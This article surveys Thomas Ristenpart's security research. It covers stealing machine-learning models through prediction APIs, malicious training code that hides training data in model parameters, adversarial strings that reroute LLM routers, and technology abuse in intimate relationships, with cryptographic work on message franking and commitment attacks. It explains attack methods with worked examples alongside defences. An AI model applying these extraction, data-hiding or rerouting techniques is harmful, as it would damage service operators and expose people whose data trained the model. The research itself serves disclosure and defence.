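The attacker chooses the $x$ values and receives $p$, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. With $n+1$ unknowns, $n+1$ queries are enough as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

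Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan from income and debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds. The attacker sends three made-up applicants:

| Income | Debt | Score returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $\beta=0.5$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1+\beta=2.5$ |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2+\beta=-0.5$ |

So $\beta=0.5$, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. For an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3, the attacker can calculate the log-odds, $4-3+0.5=1.5$, and the score, 0.82, without paying the lender for another query. The number of queries needed to copy the model depends only on the number of features, not on how much data or money went into training.

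In local tests on yes-or-no models, the attack needed 41 queries on average and never more than 113. Neural networks took more queries because their equations are nonlinear, so the attacker has to search for a solution. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs.

Decision trees needed a different method, because their scores do not vary smoothly with the input. Every input that ends at the same point in the tree gets the same score, so the score works as a label for that point. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes when the label changes, which reveals the test the tree applies to that feature. BigML also accepted queries with features left blank, which let the attacker work down from the top of the tree.

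The researchers tried both methods on live services, attacking only models they had trained in their own accounts. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested:

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
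| BigML | Decision tree, steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents.

Stealing a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Reconstructing all 40 faces from the 2015 experiment through an API would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the network with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed the faces on their own computer.

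The obvious defence is to return only the answer and withhold the score. The attacker can still train a new model on the answers, choosing queries near the boundary where the original switches from one answer to another. For yes-or-no models, this took 827 queries on average to reach 99 per cent agreement with the original. Models with several possible answers took about 26,000 queries, a hundred times as many as with scores. Withholding scores therefore meant that theft took more queries, but did not prevent it. Rounding the scores helped less here than it had for faces. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the equation-solving attack, and even at two places the attack did much better than one without scores.

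### Hiding data in a model

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied malicious training software. For example, a hospital might train a model on its records with code from an outside supplier. It runs the code on a sealed computer, so the supplier never sees the records, but later publishes the model or lets people query it. The malicious code copies the training data into the model itself. Unlike model inversion, which Song and Shmatikov had criticized, this attack does not depend on population statistics.

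If the supplier can download the finished model, the code can hide data in the model's parameters. Each parameter is a 32-bit number, and the last 20 or so bits hardly affect the predictions, so the code overwrites them with compressed records. One text classifier stored 70 per cent of its training documents this way with no loss of accuracy.

If the supplier can only send queries, the code instead adds artificial examples to the training data. For a model that classifies faces as male or female, it generates meaningless images and labels each one "male" or "female" to represent a 0 or a 1 from a secret photograph. The network memorises these labels while learning its real task. The supplier later regenerates the same images, submits them and reads the photograph back one bit at a time. A face of 2,500 pixels, at four bits a pixel, takes 10,000 queries. The team recovered 17 faces from one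 such model. Its accuracy fell from 97.4 to 96.9 per cent, so a customer who checked only accuracy would probably have accepted it.

Song and colleagues wrote that ordinary deep neural networks were not known to leak specific training data. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) soon showed that they could. In its experiments, networks memorised rare, random items from their training data without any malicious code, and long before further training began to harm performance on new data.

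### Language models

The largest model that Tramèr and colleagues copied had about 412,000 parameters. Leading language models have many billions, too many to recover by solving for each one, but the 2016 approach still works on part of them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in 2024 by Nicholas Carlini, Tramèr and others, describes how to recover a model's last layer, up to a change of coordinates. This layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, so an attacker who collects enough scores can count those ways and recover the layer. The attack cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models, and it did not recover their other layers. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

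Distillation copies a model's abilities instead of its parameters. The attacker trains another model on the original's written answers, much as the 2016 attackers did when a service withheld its confidence scores. The copy can be valuable to a competitor even if it doesn't closely match the original. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its Claude models.

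The 2016 paper won a USENIX Security test-of-time award in August 2026. Ristenpart says in the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026) that companies spend heavily on training systems such as Claude and ChatGPT and want to keep the parameters confidential while charging people to use them. He explains that the more an interface reveals about how a model reached a prediction, the more a malicious user learns from each query. He calls making interfaces harder to exploit a continuing challenge. Restricting scores helps against the 2024 attack but does little against distillation, because a company can't withhold the written answers its customers pay for. A company that relies on its interface for protection has to spot suspicious patterns of use instead.

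Ristenpart has also studied systems that combine several language models. Operators of these systems can save money with a router, a program that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), by Avital Shafran, Roei Schuster, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, showed that a user can control which model the router picks by adding a specially chosen string of text to the question. The same string can be used with any question, and adding it did not make the answers worse. A customer could use this to get the expensive model every time at the operator's expense. The attack worked on both open-source and commercial routers.

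A later study, *RerouteGuard* (2026), tested three such attacks on four routers and found an average success rate above 80 per cent. The added text often works by making a question look more complex than it is. The study's proposed filter, trained to distinguish apparent from real complexity, caught almost all of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4 per cent of ordinary questions.

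## Cornell Tech and Toronto: technology abuse and encrypted messaging

Ristenpart joined Cornell Tech and Cornell's computer science department as an associate professor in May 2015. He received tenure in May 2019 and later became a full professor. Since January 2026 he has recruited students only at Toronto, according to his University of Toronto page. Much of his work since 2015 concerns abuse by people who use phones and accounts to control a partner and by people who send harmful messages over encrypted services.

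### An attacker who knows the victim

In Ristenpart's cloud and password research, the attacker was usually a stranger who rented a virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim's or stole a database. In technology abuse, the attacker may be a partner who knows the victim's passwords, shares a phone contract with them or bought their phone. Ordinary security measures treat anyone who can unlock a device as its rightful user. Adeona, the laptop tracker he helped build in 2008, was designed on the assumption that the laptop's owner could be trusted, but an abuser may legally own the device a victim carries.

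Ristenpart studied this problem with Nicola Dell and Diana Freed of Cornell Tech, Karen Levy of Cornell University and others. They worked with the New York City mayor's office for domestic violence, whose Family Justice Centers offer survivors legal help, housing assistance and other services. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, held 11 focus groups there with 39 survivors, some in English and some in Spanish. They also interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts they identified 27 types of attack, in four categories:

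| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ownership of devices and accounts | Seeing a partner's calls through a family phone plan; giving a child a phone to learn what happens in the other parent's home |
| Compromise of devices and accounts | Forcing a partner to reveal a password; guessing the answers to security questions |
| Harmful messages and posts | Sending 200 texts a day; making threats from fake profiles |
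| Exposure of private information | Publishing intimate images; revealing that someone has HIV |

Few of these attacks need technical skill. Twenty-six participants reported that abusers had "hacked" into accounts, often by guessing or resetting passwords using what they knew about the victim. Fifteen suspected spyware, but the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases. These counts combine survivors' own experiences with professionals' accounts of their clients, so they do not show how common each attack is.

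Freed and colleagues called the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary", someone who logs in as the victim and does only what the ordinary user interface allows, so fixing software bugs does not stop them. The researchers suggested that designers review new features from an abuser's point of view. For example, removing a list of recently visited places from an app's welcome page may inconvenience an abuser much more than it does other users. They also considered a second, secret password that would reveal hidden files, but thought an abuser might find the software suspicious and victims might struggle to use it under pressure.

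All the survivors were women, and only one said she still lived with her partner, so the study provides less evidence about people still living with an abuser. The paper won a best-paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

### Spyware and dual-use apps

Chatterjee, Ristenpart, Damon McCoy of New York University and others examined the software in "The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence" (2018). They searched the web and app stores for tools an abuser might look for, and used machine learning to help sort the results. They found several hundred relevant apps. Dozens were overt spyware, but most were "dual-use", meaning they had a legitimate purpose such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child. In *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships*, a presentation for the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the researchers, Doerfler, showed an advertisement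 for a product called HelloSpy with the words "Catch Cheating Spouses".

Anti-virus programs did not flag dual-use apps as a threat. Adding them to a list of malicious software would not solve the problem, because a location-sharing app that is useful to one couple may be a means of control in another. A scanner can detect the app but not whether both people agreed to it.

Ristenpart says the study led Google to restrict advertisements for search terms related to partner abuse and to change its Play app store policy. Those changes make spyware harder to promote but do not affect apps already on a victim's phone. In 2022, Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues still described apps capable of surveillance as easily available because of their legitimate uses (*A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*).

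In 2020, Emily Tseng, Ristenpart and colleagues studied attackers by analysing online forums where people discussed how to monitor their partners. Their paper won a distinguished-paper award at USENIX Security and third place in that year's Internet Defense Prize, which Facebook sponsored.

### A clinic for computer security

Survivors who suspected surveillance had few sources of help, because social workers often lacked the technical knowledge and phone shops did not know how to deal with abuse. In *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence*, Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) proposed that trained technologists see victims in person, much as doctors see patients. They developed the consultation procedure through 14 focus groups with 56 professionals, revising it until several groups in a row had nothing new to suggest.

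A consultation works like this:

1. A social worker or another professional who knows the survivor's history refers them to the service. The researchers call the survivor a client.
2. The consultant asks what worries the client most and lets them lead the conversation. A questionnaire reminds the consultant to raise other topics, such as whether children take their devices on visits to the abuser.
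3. The consultant draws a "technograph", a map of the client's devices, accounts and family. It can reveal indirect routes into an account, such as a child's phone that can receive its security codes.
4. With permission, the consultant connects the client's phone by cable to a laptop running a program called ISDi. The program lists the phone's apps and highlights risky ones. It installs nothing on the phone, because some spyware reports new apps to the abuser.
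5. The consultant and client check settings by hand, including location sharing, backups and the list of devices logged in to each account.
6. The consultant explains the findings and options. The client discusses the possible dangers with a professional before deciding what to change, and may first photograph the evidence for a court case.

The discussion of dangers matters because an abuser who loses access may become violent. A paralegal in one focus group could think of cases where leaving spyware in place would be better. The team also tested whether an abuser could detect the scan. Five of six powerful spyware products gave no sign of it. The sixth, Cerberus, let the abuser retrieve system logs that showed a USB connection but not its purpose.

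In a six-month field study, the team saw 44 clients, who brought 105 devices, and found security problems for 23 of the clients. Fourteen clients used passwords that the abuser knew or could guess, and 12 had accounts that listed an unknown device or one belonging to the abuser. The team found possible spyware for only three clients. Almost all the clients had already left the abuser and replaced or reset their devices, which would have removed most spyware. ISDi flagged 79 apps, of which 18 were false alarms. The other 61 were dual-use apps, and clients recognised all but one of them.

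The study provides good evidence that consultations find problems other services miss, but much less evidence that they make people safer. A guessable password could plausibly explain a leak, but the team usually could not prove that the abuser had used it. They also did not measure whether abuse or unauthorised logins fell afterwards. The centres' leaders had not reported any retaliation against clients, which is reassuring but is not a systematic follow-up. The consultations detected no problems for nineteen clients, and many left visibly relieved, although Havron and colleagues acknowledge that a consultation can miss problems.

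Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019), in *Is my phone hacked?*, analysed consultations with 31 of the survivors in more detail. These survivors readily handed over their devices and sometimes expected advice outside the consultants' expertise, such as how to document evidence for a court case. The researchers worried that survivors and professionals were coming to depend on a service that a small research team might not be able to sustain.

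The research led to the founding of the Clinic to End Tech Abuse, a Cornell Tech project that works directly with survivors in New York City and trains local case workers. During the COVID-19 pandemic the clinic created a remote service. Its director told Newswise that this raised the problem of advising people whose partners might be monitoring their calls and emails. The New York charity Sanctuary for Families reported in its 2024 fiscal year review that it was launching its own clinic in partnership with the Cornell Tech one.

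In 2019, the mayor's office named Ristenpart an Advocate of New York City for his work on clinical computer security. Papers by the group won best-paper awards at CSCW, a conference on collaborative computing, in 2020 and at CHI in 2022.

### Reporting an encrypted message

Harassment by message raises a different technical problem. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a platform that receives a complaint cannot normally tell whether the sender really wrote the words in it. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking in 2016. It uses HMAC, a method of hashing data together with a secret key. The 2021 essay *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* describes how Facebook processes the tags. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message $M$:

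1. Alice's phone picks a random number $N$ and computes $T=\mathrm{HMAC}(N,M)$. It encrypts $M$ and $N$ for Bob and sends the result with $T$.
2. Facebook cannot read $M$, but it uses its own secret key $K$ to compute $R=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,T\,\|\,\text{context})$. The context includes the sender, the recipient and the time. Facebook passes $T$ and $R$ to Bob with the encrypted message.
3. Bob's phone decrypts $M$ and $N$ and checks that they produce $T$. If they don't, the phone discards the message without showing it.
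4. If Bob reports the message, his phone sends Facebook $M$, $N$, $R$ and the context. Facebook recomputes $T$ and then $R$. If its result matches Bob's $R$, Alice sent that message.

The value $T$ is a commitment. It reveals nothing useful about the message to someone who lacks $N$, and nobody can feasibly find a different message and number that produce the same $T$. Bob therefore can't invent a message and blame Alice, and Alice can't send a message that Bob can read but not report, because his phone checks $T$ first. In 2017 Paul Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Ristenpart formally defined both guarantees and proved that Facebook's method for text messages met them.

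### One ciphertext, two pictures

Facebook handled photographs and videos differently because franking a large file was slow. The sender's phone encrypted the file with AES-GCM, a fast and common method, and uploaded it. The phone then sent the file's key and identifier in a small franked message. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed in *Fast Message Franking* (2018) that a sender could use this arrangement to deliver an abusive picture that the recipient could not report.

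AES-GCM uses the key to produce a stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the file by exclusive-or. It also attaches a tag, a short value that the recipient's software checks before accepting the file. This check reliably detects tampering by anyone who doesn't know the key, but here the attacker is the sender, who chooses the keys.

A sender who knows two keys can make one ciphertext with a tag that is valid under both by leaving one block of the ciphertext free and solving an equation for it. Suppose, in ordinary arithmetic, that the tag is $3x+5$ under one key and $5x+1$ under the other, where $x$ is the free block. Choosing $x=2$ makes both tags 11. The real calculation uses 128-bit blocks and different arithmetic, but is just as easy for a computer. Image formats allow data that viewing software ignores, so the sender can arrange the rest of the ciphertext to decrypt to an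 abusive picture under one key and a harmless one under the other.

The sender uploads this ciphertext once and sends the recipient two messages, one with each key. The recipient sees both pictures and reports them. Facebook's software decrypted each reported file but kept only the first picture for each identifier, so if the harmless picture came first, the abusive one never reached the moderators. Facebook changed its software and paid the researchers a bounty.

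Dodis and colleagues also designed a faster franking method that needs only one pass of a standard hash function over the file. They showed that designs as efficient as AES-GCM, with one block-cipher call per block and a fixed set of keys, could not be proven to give the required commitment.

### From reporting to password guessing

An encryption method is "committing" if nobody can make a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under more than one key. Until 2018 a lack of commitment seemed to matter only in specialised applications. In *Partitioning Oracle Attacks* (2021), Len, Grubbs and Ristenpart showed that non-committing encryption could also help an attacker guess passwords.

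Suppose a server derives its encryption key from one of 1,024 likely passwords. The attacker makes a ciphertext that decrypts under the keys for 512 of them and sends it to the server. If the server's response reveals whether decryption succeeded, the attacker learns which half of the list contains the password. Repeatedly halving the list identifies the password in ten queries, while guessing one password at a time could take about a thousand. Each extra key adds an equation like the one in the picture attack, so the attacker needs a longer ciphertext with more free blocks.

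The researchers tried this on Shadowsocks, a tool for evading internet censorship. Its servers silently ignored invalid ciphertexts, but successful decryption had a side effect that an attacker could observe remotely. In simulations with leaked passwords, the attacker recovered a user's password 20 per cent of the time with 124 ciphertexts, compared with about 60,000 for ordinary guessing. Because the ciphertexts were large, the new attack used more bandwidth than ordinary guessing at that success rate, but less at 70 per cent. The attack does not work against long random keys, because there are far too many possible keys to divide up this way.

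Len and colleagues helped the Shadowsocks community reduce the risk, and the developers of the file-encryption tool age changed it in response to the attacks. The researchers recommended committing encryption as the default for general use, with other methods kept for applications that demonstrably don't need commitment. Ristenpart and colleagues later broke the commitment of several more encryption methods in *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*.

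The recommendation has influenced discussion of standards. In a proposal for a 2023 NIST workshop, Bellare, Hoang and Wu wrote that a modest level of commitment, 64-bit security, adds little overhead. They argued that standards should aim for 128 bits, because an attacker can search for a suitable ciphertext without contacting the victim.

### Tracing forwarded messages

Franking identifies whoever sent a message to the person reporting it. When a false rumour spreads through many chats, that sender may be a friend who believed it. In *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2019), Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart proposed a way to find the source. Each forwarded copy has a new key, and the platform stores a link to the previous copy, encrypted so that only this key can open it. If a recipient reports the message, their phone gives the platform the key for their copy, and the platform opens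 one link after another until it reaches the original sender. A second version reveals the whole forwarding tree, including people on branches that the recipient never saw.

Tracing could help a platform stop someone who repeatedly starts rumours, instead of punishing people who pass them on. It could also expose a whistleblower or the members of a political group. The issue became more pressing in 2021, when India required large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Thinking about traceability* (2021), doubted that tracing would catch criminals who tried to evade it. He also pointed out that tracing is difficult even without encryption, because the provider has to follow the content back through every account that forwarded it.

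The design by Tyagi and colleagues keeps a message's path secret until a recipient reports the message, so a platform cannot trace every conversation at will. This addresses part of the privacy objection, but a single report can expose everyone on the path, and the person who makes it may be a government informer. The platform also has to decide which reports justify a trace, and it cannot use cryptography to do so.

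Franking confirms the identity of someone the recipient was already talking to, whereas tracing can identify strangers. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* nonetheless argues that franking is already a form of traceability, since Facebook computes the tags for every message whether or not anyone reports it. Later proposals tried to reveal fewer people. Green co-authored one of them, *How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025), which set out to identify only the originators of messages forwarded many times, while keeping everyone else anonymous.

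### Recent work

In 2025 Armin Namavari and Ristenpart extended franking from single messages to conversations. A moderator may need several messages to understand a complaint, because the meaning of a reply such as "yes, do it" depends on the question before it. Their method, transcript franking, lets a user report selected parts of a conversation and the moderator verify the words and order of the messages. It works for both group and two-person conversations.

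Ristenpart described the wider aim of his abuse research in a lecture at the University of Waterloo in March 2026. In the abstract of *For All Tomorrow's Survivors*, he contrasts the criminals and governments that traditional computer security focuses on with "interpersonal" attackers, such as partners, relatives and close acquaintances, who want to harm a person and not just their technology. He says his work combines running clinics, campaigning for new laws and policies, and redesigning security tools. He also says protecting people from attackers they know can conflict with protecting them from other threats.

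Account logs are an example of this conflict. Many services show users which devices have logged in to their accounts, and the clinic's consultants rely on these lists, but the entries are often vague and an attacker can fake some of the details. Giving every device a permanent, recognisable identity would make the lists more reliable, but it would also help companies track their users. In 2025 Carolina Ortega Pérez, Alaa Daffalla and Ristenpart proposed encrypted access logging to avoid this trade-off. A device attaches an encrypted record of its identity when it logs in. The service stores the record but cannot read it, while the account's owner can decrypt it to see which device was used. An abuser who uses the victim's own phone would still appear in the log as the victim.
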